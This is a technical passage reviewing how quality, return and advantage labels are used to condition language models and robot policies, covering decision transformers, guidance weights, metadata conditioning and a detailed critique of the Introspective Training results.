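An ideal model given the label "good" reproduces the texts that the judge marked good, in the same proportions as in the training data. With unlimited data, a model trained only on those texts would learn the same thing.

When a model writes a single answer, two of the theorem's conditions hold automatically. The next state is deterministic because each token the model chooses is added to the text, and the reward is deterministic too if the judge's score depends only on the text. The target is consistent because the label never changes. The remaining condition is coverage, which requires the label to be common enough in the data. If it is, an ideal model's answers get that label from that judge every time.

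But the judge makes mistakes. Suppose that 20% of the recorded answers to a question are correct, and that the judge marks 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones as good. Out of 100 answers, 18 correct ones and 16 wrong ones carry the label, and

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{good}) = \frac{18}{18 + 16} \approx 0.53.$$

The model's accuracy rises from 20% to only 53%, even though the judge labels 82% of the answers correctly. Most of the remaining error comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts. Accuracy would rise only to 56% if the judge accepted every correct answer, but to 82% if it accepted 5% of the wrong answers instead of 20%.

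The judge's mistakes do the most harm on hard questions, where wrong answers greatly outnumber correct ones. If only 2% of the recorded answers are correct, conditioning on the original judge's label raises accuracy to only about 8%. The result is worse if the mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if the judge tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, conditioning on "good" also means that more of the model's wrong answers, as a share, sound confident.

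In tasks with several turns, luck affects the score again, because the score also depends on what a user, a tool or another program does. Suppose a support assistant can ask for a customer's model number, after which the customer always rates the conversation 4 out of 5. It can also guess immediately, which gets a 5 one time in ten and a 1 otherwise. If the label is the exact rating, a model conditioned on a 5 will guess, which gives an average rating of 1.4. A broader label for ratings of 4 or more would mostly avoid this. If the training data contains both strategies equally often, 50 of every 55 conversations with that label begin with the question, so a model conditioned on it asks the question 91% of the time.

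Coverage is harder to judge for text than for a robot, because it depends on how often the label occurs for prompts like the user's. The top label might be common overall but almost absent for difficult proofs, and in the code used for Introspective Training the top tier is rare. The top label is also rarer for long texts. If each of the 20 steps in a proof is independently right half the time, about one recorded proof in a million is right throughout.

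Labels on shorter pieces ease this problem. If each step has its own label, half of all steps are marked good, and a model can be given that label before each step it writes. It could then combine good steps into a correct proof even if no recorded proof was entirely correct, which a single label for the whole proof rules out. Korbak and colleagues label each sentence or line in this way. The drawback is that a valid step may not help complete the proof.

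### Better targets from learned values

Several repairs rely on a learned value, an estimate of the return an agent can still earn from a given state if it acts well. Yamagata and colleagues use learned values to correct the training labels. They first learn the values from the data with conservative Q-learning, then go backwards through each episode. Wherever a state's learned value is higher than its recorded return-to-go, they use the learned value to calculate the previous step's return-to-go.

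In the graph example, the first walk had a return of −7 from S, but the second reached the goal two steps after A. Q-learning can use the second walk to give A a value of −2. The new label for the step from S to A is then −1 − 2 = −3. An operator can now request −3 at S, and the subtraction rule alone changes the request to −2 at A, so the model takes the short route.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this on a six-by-six grid with 100 random episodes. The best possible return was 50, but none of the episodes had a positive return. At its best point in training, the Decision Transformer scored 15.9 with the original labels and 42.2 with the corrected ones, while conservative Q-learning scored 40.0. In the largest of four robot mazes, the corrected labels raised the score from 1.4 to 35.0. But on one Walker dataset with delayed rewards, the corrected labels lowered the score from 64.6 to 30.3,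 because Q-learning had overestimated the value of most states. Making the estimates more cautious raised the score only to 46.9.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs this problem by changing the requested return while keeping the training labels the same. At every step, the program requests the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from the current state, instead of subtracting rewards from a fixed target. In the two-step example, it requests 0 at the start point and 1 at the midpoint, so the model wins whenever it reaches the midpoint. The model still reaches the midpoint only half the time, because both moves from the start point have led to a return of 0. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which looks several steps ahead, can find the best policy that the data support.

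They also prove that the basic rule never does worse than a consistent target, but this can't hold when luck is involved. In the gamble, the highest recorded return is 1, so the rule sets a target of 1 and earns 0.1, while a consistent target of 0.9 earns 0.9.

The penalty that Yang and Zhang added to the Decision Transformer's training also relies on learned values. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the model approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows. This gives a definite meaning to requests above every recorded return. They also tested their model and the Decision Transformer on a task neither had trained on, making a robot run at a chosen speed with the requested return as the only control. Their model scored −142 and the Decision Transformer scored −765, where scores nearer zero are better.

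For text, a learned value would predict, partway through an answer, the score that the finished answer could get. A developer could use such predictions to give a high label to the sound first half of a failed proof. The Walker result is a reason for caution, because an overly optimistic predictor gives high labels to bad beginnings.

### Labels based on advantage

A return depends on both the quality of an action and the difficulty of the situation. A robot that starts with a crumpled shirt takes longer to fold it than one that starts with a flat shirt, however well it moves. The advantage of an action corrects for this by subtracting the return expected before the action from the return expected after taking it.

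Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage labels to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for failure. If the next few steps go better than predicted by more than a set threshold, the training sequence has "Advantage: positive" before the action; otherwise it has "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. The robot then makes new attempts with the positive label, and the developers retrain both networks on all the data.

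On folding varied laundry and making espresso, this more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model before it learned from its own attempts. The new attempts and the human corrections contributed to that gain, so it does not measure the effect of the labels alone. For a better test of the labels, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train models to fold T-shirts and shorts with two other methods, one that weighted each action by its advantage and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both models completed far fewer folds per hour than the labelled model.

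Advantage labels can also reduce the effect of luck. In the gamble example, the recorded behaviour earns 0.5 on average, so the safe action has an advantage of 0.4 and the gamble −0.4. If the labels are based on these averages, the gamble gets the negative label even when it wins. The robot labels don't fully remove the effect of luck, because they use what happened over the next few steps of a single attempt.

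The equivalent for text would be to subtract the average score of answers to the same prompt from each answer's score. The label "good" would then mean better than the average answer to that question, and easy questions would no longer receive most of the high labels. Estimating that average requires several answers to each prompt or a model that predicts it, but most web documents exist in only one version.

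### Sharpening the request with guidance

It's also possible to strengthen the effect of a label after training. Guidance comes from image generation, where it makes a picture match its description more closely. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, applied it to actions. They raise the label's probability to a power $w$:

$$\pi_w(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\;P(\text{good} \mid s, a)^w.$$

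A weight of 0 gives the recorded behaviour, 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and higher values favour actions that are more reliably good. By Bayes' rule, the program can calculate this from the model's own predictions with and without the label:

$$\log \pi_w(a \mid s) = \log \beta(a \mid s) + w\left[\log \pi(a \mid s, \text{good}) - \log \beta(a \mid s)\right] + \text{const.}$$

One network can supply both predictions if the developer leaves the label out of some training examples, about 10% in this case. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) describes the same calculation for the token probabilities of diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several passes. The condition in that paper is something like a prompt, but a quality label could replace it.

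In the judge example, suppose every correct answer has a 90% chance of being marked good and every wrong one a 20% chance. With a weight of 2, the share of correct answers rises from 53% to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^2}{0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.84,$$

and with a weight of 3 it reaches 96%. But this only works if the judge's errors are random. A judge that always accepts the same fifth of the wrong answers gives each answer a probability of either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so accuracy stays at 53% for any positive weight. Frans and colleagues note that this also applies in theory to the yes-or-no labels in some of their experiments, although higher weights still helped in practice.

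They prove that guidance improves on the recorded behaviour if an action with a higher advantage is always at least as likely to get the label. A label for the exact return of 1 in the gamble breaks that condition, because only the worse action can earn it. With that label, a higher guidance weight has no effect, and the model still gambles every time.

In simulated tasks where the label was a goal to reach, Frans and colleagues compared a weight of 3 with ordinary conditioning. The higher weight raised the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. In one large maze, success rose from 4% to 30%. In their tests with learned values, performance improved as the weight increased, but broke down beyond a certain point. Amin and colleagues warn that high weights can push a robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. They kept the weight at 1 for their main results and used the advantage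 threshold to control how selective the positive label was.

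## How quality labels are made and placed in training text

For the robot arms, one threshold set how selective the positive label was. A developer who labels text has more to decide: what produces the score, how to write the score down, how much text each label covers, where the label goes, whether the model should learn to predict the label, and how much text to leave unlabelled.

The table shows a short document labelled under three schemes that researchers have tried. The labels, in bold, are invented. The document's last sentence is wrong, because food cooks more slowly in cooler water.

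| Scheme | What the model reads in training | Does it learn to predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad before each sentence | **good** Water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains. **good** At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C. **bad** This makes food cook faster. | Yes |
| Two-digit score before the document | **34** Water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C. This makes food cook faster. | No |
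| One-digit score after the document | Water boils at a lower temperature on high mountains. At 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C. This makes food cook faster. **3** | Yes |

### Where the score comes from

Labelling text with a rule takes the least effort. To label Python code, Korbak and colleagues ran a program that checks each line against Python's style guide, and a single violation made a line "bad". A rule applies the same standard every time, but only to what it checks. For example, the line `return items[len(items)]` follows the style guide but crashes when run.

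A small classifier can score text for qualities that are hard to define with rules. For offensive language, Korbak and colleagues used a classifier with 124 million parameters, trained on people's ratings of online comments. They split their documents into sentences before scoring them because the comments used for training were short.

A large language model can also supply the ratings that a classifier learns from. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) used scores made this way for FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. A language model with 70 billion parameters rated about 410,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A linear model then learned to predict those ratings and scored the other pages. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score at least 3 after rounding.

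The most flexible option is to have a language model judge every document, as Cui and colleagues did with a written rubric, but this can take a lot of compute. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) had a model with 8 billion parameters write a two- or three-word topic for each training document. This took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, about as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labelling takes up a smaller share of the total compute when the same labels are used to train a larger model.

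When nearly all the texts in a collection are good, their scores are too similar for the labels to distinguish them. For one such collection, Cui and colleagues had the judge compare documents in pairs instead.

Some labels need no judge. Gao and colleagues mainly used the web address that comes with each page, which carries some of the same information as a quality score. Fan and colleagues found that a model trained with addresses represented document quality better than one trained without labels.

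### Coarse labels, fine numbers and written critiques

Korbak and colleagues used two labels, and Cui and colleagues used five. Fan and colleagues tested whether a finer scale helps by training a series of 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, changing only the label. The coarse quality label was the rounded score (3, 4 or 5), and the fine one was the unrounded score times ten, a whole number from 25 to 50. They also tried using web addresses and descriptions of each page's topic and format as labels. The coarse descriptions came from a fixed list of 576 combinations, while a language model wrote the fine ones freely, for example "healthy cooking, personal blog".

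The table gives the average accuracy on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percent.

| Label | In front of the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 | not tested |

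With the fine quality score placed before the text, the model reached the unlabelled model's final accuracy after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. It also took 60 billion tokens with web addresses, and 80 billion with fine topic labels. Placing the coarse quality score before the text gave no gain.

Fan and colleagues conclude that fine detail makes a label useful. For quality scores, the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. The fine score's whole advantage over the coarse one comes from two of the nine tests, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge. The coarse score's results also come from a single training run because it did not beat the baseline, whereas the researchers averaged three runs for the labels that did. On CommonsenseQA, just adding a pair of empty label markers to every text changed the result by 1.6 points. The evidence from topic labels is stronger, because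 the fine version did better on eight of the nine tests.

Another reason for doubt is that the five blank tokens produced about two thirds of the fine score's gain, even though they were identical in front of every document and so gave the model no information about it. Fan and colleagues found that the amount of attention the model gave these tokens differed between good and poor documents, which suggests that it had learned to use them to track quality. Because the tokens are always the same, though, a user can't request anything with them.

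Putting two useful labels in front of each document did not combine their benefits. A model given both the web address and the fine quality score learned faster at first, but ended up about level with the unlabelled model. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi combined the address with the coarse score in an earlier study with the same setup, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), and the average fell to 46.1. They suggest the two labels sort the documents in conflicting ways.

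The wording of a label seems to matter little for learning. Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the model did just as well, so it was enough for the labels to show which documents belonged together. Wording matters more when someone writes the request, because a user can make up a plausible web address for a trivia site but not a meaningful random string.

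Developers also have to choose between new tokens and ordinary words for the labels. Korbak and colleagues added two new tokens to the vocabulary. When they did this to an already trained model, its performance dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training, even though they had set the new tokens' starting values close to the average of the existing ones. Cui and colleagues use ordinary words, which avoids this problem.

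A written critique of the document about boiling water might read "Clear and specific, but wrong about cooking times". This separates two qualities that a score of 34 combines. But hardly any two documents share a critique, so the model has to learn from the words that critiques have in common. Fine scores have a milder version of this problem because fewer pages share each score. For example, a coarse score of 5 covers every page with a fine score of 50, along with many pages whose fine scores are lower.

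### How much text one label covers

A single label for a long text has to combine its good and bad parts. Suppose one sentence in 20 contains an error, and errors occur independently. A 20-sentence document then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, so most documents would be labelled "bad" if a single error were enough. Labelling by average sentence quality would make nearly all of them "good", and the model would learn to make occasional errors under a "good" label.

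Short units avoid this, but someone or something has to supply the labels while the model writes. For ordinary prose, Korbak and colleagues gave the model the "good" label once at the start and then kept it from generating either label token. For code, they let the model write "good" before each new line, kept it from writing "bad", and deleted the labels afterwards.

Labelling each paragraph is a compromise between labelling smaller and larger units of text. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes splitting documents at blank lines and having a language model tag each piece with its topic, style, sentiment and similar features. When Cui and colleagues fine-tune a model on dialogues, they give each conversation a single label, so a good reply and a poor one in the same conversation carry the same label. They put the label in the system message, the block of instructions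 before the first turn.

Models train on sequences of limited length, so a long document is split across several. Fan and colleagues, who use sequences of 4,096 tokens, repeat the label for each piece so that the later ones have it too.

### In front of the text, after it, or outside it

Let $x$ be the text and $c$ its label. If the model learns to predict both, the training sum splits in two, in a way that depends on which comes first:

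$$\text{label in front: } \log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c), \qquad \text{label after: } \log p(x) + \log p(c \mid x).$$

If the label comes after the text, the model generates each token before it reaches the label, so a user cannot use the label to request good text. During training, the model also has to predict the label from the text. This may still improve the model, because grading a text requires some understanding of it.

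Fan and colleagues found that this exercise helped with the coarse score, and the model matched the baseline after 80 billion tokens. Placing the fine score after the text gave almost no benefit. They suggest that the model became too specialised in grading. It predicted the two-digit scores very accurately, but its internal representations contained less information about the topic of the text.

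The results on individual tests give little support to that explanation. The model with the fine score did badly on only one test, Social IQA, where it got 36.5% and the model with the coarse score got 40.6%. On the other eight tests, both averaged 48.0%.

A model trained to grade text could also write several answers to a question, predict a score for each, and keep the best. The prompt would not need to request high quality, but answering each question would take several times as much compute.

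In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the label out of the text. They are concerned that a label in the text has to compete with the text around it. A model infers what kind of document it is in from the text so far, so whoever writes the prompt can steer it away from the requested behaviour. In their design, a separate network processes the labels, and the network that generates the text uses the output at every token. Information flows only from the label network to the text network, so nothing in the prompt can change how the model represents the labels.

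Castillo and colleagues used labels that describe content. They made 844 labels by filtering and grouping features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which match recognisable concepts. For each stretch of about 256 tokens, the model receives some labels as present and some as absent. In training, they also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for prediction and forced the model to rely on the labels. A version with 400 million parameters was easier to steer, and harder to divert with hostile prompts, than a conventional model of the same size and training recipe. The labels could in principle include a quality score.

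### Whether the model learns to predict the label

When the label comes first, a developer can leave it out of the loss. This removes the term $\log p(c)$ and keeps $\log p(x \mid c)$, so the model still learns to use the label. For a one-word label before a long document, this makes little difference, because the model can only learn how common each label is from $\log p(c)$. But if a 40-token critique before 400 tokens of text stays in the loss, one predicted token in 11 belongs to the critique, so part of the training teaches the model to write critiques.

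Researchers differ on whether to train the model to predict the labels. In preliminary tests, Gao and colleagues found that training on the web addresses slightly lowered accuracy, so they left them out of the loss. Fan and colleagues also left out labels placed before the text. Cui and colleagues train on their labels in pretraining but not in fine-tuning, where the system message is outside the loss anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes training texts that each begin with their type, language, domain and source. The model learned to predict these labels for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens. The developers then kept the labels in the text but dropped them from the loss, assuming that the model had by then learned to use them.

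If a label comes after the text, the loss has to include it, since otherwise the label has no effect on what the model learns from that text.

Castillo and colleagues' model learns to predict the labels of the next stretch of text and uses its own predictions when a user sets none. This is less attractive for quality labels, because a model that picks labels about as often as they appear in the training data will sometimes pick "bad". Korbak and colleagues block that token for this reason.

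### Leaving some text unlabelled

A model trained only on labelled text does poorly when the prompt has no label. Gao and colleagues tested this with 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. Across ten tests with no label in the prompt, a model trained without labels averaged 55.7%, while one trained with a web address as the label on every document averaged 50.3%.

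MeCo solves this by putting addresses in front of the first 90% of the training text and leaving them out of the last 10%. The model averaged 56.7%, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. Spreading the unlabelled 10% evenly through training gave 56.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the two schedules may be due to chance.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi preferred the even spread, because it lets a developer use the model without labels at any point in training. They also tried MeCo on FineWeb-Edu and got no improvement over standard training, but addresses with an even spread raised the average from 46.7% to 47.8%. They point out that their data, models and testing software differed from those of Gao and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues left only 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general abilities.

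Unlabelled text does not always prevent the problem. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Five two-way switches determined each string's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. The labels revealed the positions of none, one, three or all five switches, and the researchers hid the labels on half of the training strings. They then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled string and counted how often it completed the string grammatically.

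| Switches revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely after a short prompt. After a longer prompt, the models trained with one or three labels did somewhat better than the model trained with none. Average next-token loss was nearly identical for all the models, so the failure was not visible in it.

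Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two steps. To continue a prompt $x$ with $y$, a model without a label has to consider every label $j$ that might apply:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x).$$

Labelled training makes the first factor easier to learn, because the model sees $j$, but it gives the model less practice at the second factor, working out the label from the text. Only a long prompt contains enough clues to make up for this. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to read the switch positions from the models' internal activity. When three or five switches had been revealed in training, they could do no better than chance after five symbols.

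By this reasoning, a model trained with quality labels is most likely to go wrong on a short question with no label in front. The effect should be much weaker than with the grammars, because a quality label narrows what comes next far less than five switches do. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's results fit this: with no worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with coarse quality scores averaged 45.8%, 0.9 points below the unlabelled model. With five examples, which make the prompt much longer, the gap was 0.1 points. Web addresses also helped much more with the longer prompts.

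A model trained with labels in front of its training text can also be given a label when it is used. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues tested every such model with an empty label. Their results therefore show how labels affect what a model learns, but not whether it writes better text when asked for high quality.

In the earlier study, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi made such a request by putting "Quality Score: 5" in front of each test prompt, using the same coarse-score model that averages 46.6% in the table above. The average rose to 47.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from CommonsenseQA, where accuracy rose from 41.0% to 44.3%, still below the 45.1% of the model trained without labels. For their requests, Gao and colleagues invented web addresses to suit each test, and MeCo's average rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The choice of address could make a larger difference. On CommonsenseQA without worked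 examples, accuracy was 60.9% with a real trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

Leaving some text unlabelled also lets guidance strengthen a label's effect. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi used a guidance weight of 1.5 on 50 prompts about health and 50 about history, and had GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10. Guidance towards "Quality Score: 5" raised the rating from 8.20 to 8.69 on health and from 5.36 to 6.45 on history. But on history, a model trained without labels improved more with the same words and guidance, from 5.52 to 7.04. Strong guidance can also distort the content. With a label for fashion blogs and a weight of 4, a model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

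FineWeb-Edu is a difficult collection for testing whether a model writes better text when asked for high quality, because it contains no pages with a rounded score below 3. The label "5" therefore only separates the best pages from others that had already passed the filter.

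## Introspective Training: quality labels from pretraining to fine-tuning

The text that Cui and colleagues labelled ranged from the lowest score to the highest, unlike the text in FineWeb-Edu. They also trained larger models and asked them for good text during testing. They applied their method, Introspective Training, to pretraining, further training of existing models, and fine-tuning on example conversations.

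### How the judge scores a document

The judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba. It reasons about a document, then scores it from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency (having no wasted sentences). It briefly explains each score and ends with an overall score, which it chooses directly rather than calculating it from the other five. The table shows its scores for three documents from Crane Math, a collection of mathematical text.

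| Document | Style | Expertise | Educational value | Facts | Efficiency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to test whether dogs are heavier than cats | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| How to simplify a fraction whose denominator is missing | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Which statements about living in Los Angeles are logically equivalent | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The rubric favours demanding, textbook-like prose. The judge found no errors in the third document but marked it down partly for stating the well-known fact that Los Angeles is in California. The criteria are poorly suited to code. In one sample critique for the lowest code score, the judge objects that the text is "a code snippet, not a written pre-training document".

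Cui and colleagues trained most of the models with only the overall score, written as one of five labels: low, medium-low, medium, medium-high or high. They trained others with a one- or two-sentence critique instead. To test a model, they put a label or a critique in front of every question.

For one fine-tuning dataset, the judge compared examples in pairs. Each example took part in seven comparisons, and the researchers fitted a strength $\gamma_i$ to each one so that

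$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\gamma_i}}{e^{\gamma_i} + e^{\gamma_j}}.$$

An example whose strength is 1 higher than its rival's wins 73% of the time. The weakest 10% of examples were labelled low, the next 20% medium-low, the next 30% medium, the next 25% medium-high and the top 15% high. These fixed shares ensure that every label has examples. New instructions also told the judge to check each final answer and to prefer correct solutions to hard problems.

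### What the labelling costs

Running a judge over billions of tokens takes compute that ordinary training doesn't need, so Cui and colleagues include it in their comparisons:

$$\text{total} = 6\,N_{\text{train}}\,T_{\text{train}} + 2\,N_{\text{judge}}\,T_{\text{judge}},$$

where $N$ is a model's number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens it processes. The factors are standard estimates of the arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and training takes about three times as many as running a finished model.

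The main experiment trains a 7.5-billion-parameter model on 106 billion tokens, which takes about $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The labels cover 16.4 billion tokens of mathematics and code. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters on any one token, so reading that text takes about $10^{20}$ operations, or 2% of the training compute. Reading all 106 billion tokens would take about 13%. Generating the judge's output adds to both figures, and would roughly double them if the judge wrote as much as it read. Developers need to label the text only once, however many times they reuse it.

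### Results on a general mixture

The 106 billion tokens come from Dolmino, a mixture from the Olmo 3 project. Cui and colleagues doubled the share of Crane Math to about 12% and cut general web pages from 21% to 7.5%. The labelled and unlabelled models were trained on the same adjusted mixture. In most runs, only Crane Math and Crane Code carried labels, and together they made up about 22% of the training tokens.

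The evaluation used eight benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompts. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. HumanEval and MBPP ask for short Python functions. The other four are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

A model trained from scratch with labels on the Crane text averaged 48.7%, compared with 43.1% for ordinary training. The GSM8K score rose from 35.8% to 50.2% and the MATH score from 42.2% to 53.9%, while multiple-choice scores rose by only 1.3 points on average.

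In a second experiment, the model first trained on 95 billion tokens of ordinary text and then on the mixture. The table gives the results in percent. The second column shows the ordinary model again, with critiques added to its prompts at test time.

| Test | Ordinary | Ordinary, critique prompts | Levels on all text | Levels on Crane text | Critiques on Crane text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.7 | 29.7 | 68.5 | 41.2 | 59.5 |
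| MATH | 39.6 | 48.7 | 39.8 | 51.6 | 46.5 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 46.0 | 39.5 | 50.5 | 54.9 |
| MBPP, modified | 52.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 | 60.9 |
| Multiple choice, mean of four | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 |
| Mean of all eight | 46.8 | 49.6 | 53.2 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

GSM8K accounts for three quarters of the total gain from labelling all the text, and Cui and colleagues point out that Dolmino contains GSM8K's training problems. On the other seven tests, labelling all the text raises the average by 1.8 points over ordinary training, and labelling only the Crane text raises it by 5.5. Without GSM8K, the lead of critiques over levels shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.4.

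The GSM8K scores are also hard to interpret. The ordinary model trained from scratch got 35.8%, but the one with 95 billion extra tokens of earlier training got 29.7%. The extra training probably didn't make the model worse at arithmetic, so the score may depend a good deal on how the model sets out its answers. Cui and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of any difference is chance.

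They also compared the two methods at equal compute, counting the compute used by the judge. On code, ordinary training needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much compute to reach the same score. On mathematics it never caught up, although the gap shrank from 13.5 points a quarter of the way through the mixture to 10.7 at the end.

The paper's headline figure, up to 2.8 times less compute, comes from models trained further on mathematics or code alone, for up to 16 passes over the same collection. In some of these runs, ordinary training levels off. A modest lead in score can then mean a large ratio of compute, because ordinary training needs much more training for each further point.

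### The gain depends on requesting a label

The next table shows the model trained with levels on Crane text, tested with each possible label in the prompt and with none.

| Requested label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP, modified | Mean of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
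| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

Without a label in the prompt, the model averages 46.8%, the same as the model trained without labels. The gain and the compute savings therefore appear only when the prompt includes a label.

The average score rises with the label up to medium-high and then falls. Cui and colleagues report the medium-high scores as their main result, after trying every label on the tests themselves. With the high label, the gain over ordinary training would have been 4.9 points instead of 6.3. They gave the ordinary model the same treatment by trying all five labels in its prompts.

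The low label gives the same average score as no label, but it lowers the GSM8K score by 9.7 points and raises the modified MBPP score by 9.4.

For models trained further on a single collection, the best label varied more. After training on Crane Math, the medium label gave the best GSM8K score, 52.1%, and medium-high gave the best MATH score, 49.0%. After training on Swallow Code, a collection of programs, medium-low gave the best scores on both HumanEval (44.8%) and MBPP (60.6%). The high label gave 36.0% and 50.3%, barely above the 35.6% and 49.6% from ordinary training.

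Only about 3.5% of Swallow Code has the top score, and Cui and colleagues describe that part as templated and narrow in style. Poor coverage and a poor rubric may both be factors here. If the judge gives higher scores to code that reads like a textbook, the model learns to write such code on request, whether or not it passes more tests.

For the models trained on a single collection, every document in further training had a label. Cui and colleagues give two different MBPP scores for the Swallow Code model tested without a label, 40.1% and 47.8%, both lower than the score after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained only on labelled text. The general mixture avoids this weakness because most of its text has no label.

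### What changes in the code

These tables use a modified version of the MBPP test. In the original, the prompt describes a task and gives a sample check, such as one that calls `find_Volume` with three numbers and expects 240. The model has to take the function's name from the check. The model used a different name in 3.9% of its answers with no label in the prompt and in 58.3% with the high label, when it chose descriptive names such as `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. Nearly all of those answers crashed because the test could not find the function. The score on the original test fell from 49.6% with no label to 21.8% with the high label and 12.5% with medium-high.

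Cui and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the test. When the model used the right name under the high label, it passed 53.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% without a label. They therefore added the function's first line, which includes its name, to every prompt. The model then scored 52.1% without a label and 59.4% to 61.5% with one.

The change to MBPP considerably affects the overall result. With the original MBPP, the average over all eight tests would be 47.1% for medium-high and 46.5% for no label, a gain of only 0.6 points. The modified test better measures whether a model can program, but a user whose existing code calls `find_Volume` would hit the same crash, because the label makes the model ignore a name given in the prompt.

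All five labels do about equally well on the modified test, and the low label ties for the best score, so the quality level can't explain that gain. An error analysis of the Swallow Code model suggests another cause. Without a label, 12.5% of its MBPP answers crashed because the program used a name it had never defined, as when a programmer forgets to import a library. The low label reduced such crashes to 1.0%, and medium-low reduced them to 0.8%. On HumanEval, medium-low reduced them from 14.7% to 3.1%.

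Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer became slightly more common on both tests. Among answers without an undefined name, medium-low raises the pass rate on HumanEval from 44.0% to 46.2%, much less than the overall rise from 37.5% to 44.8%. On MBPP, the pass rate among such answers rises from 54.6% to 61.0%, about half the overall gain. Much of the improvement in code therefore comes from more complete programs.

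The high label also introduces errors. Answers to MBPP problems average 1,474 characters under the high label and 915 under medium-low. Under high, 11.7% of answers fail because of an import, often of a library the test machine doesn't have, compared with 4.1% under medium-low.

### Quality or source

When only the Crane text in the mixture has labels, a label in the prompt can steer the model towards Crane mathematics or code as well as towards a level of quality. Training another model with the labels shuffled at random among the Crane documents would separate the two effects. Cui and colleagues report neither this control nor one with the same tag on every Crane document.

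A fixed tag's effect can be roughly estimated by assuming an ideal model, which would respond to the tag with a mixture of what it writes under the five labels, weighted by how common each label is for that kind of prompt. If all five were equally common, the average over the eight tests would be about 50.8%. Marking the source would then explain 4.0 of the 6.3 points, and choosing the best level would explain the other 2.3. The source's share would be larger if most Crane documents had middling or high scores, and smaller if many had low ones.

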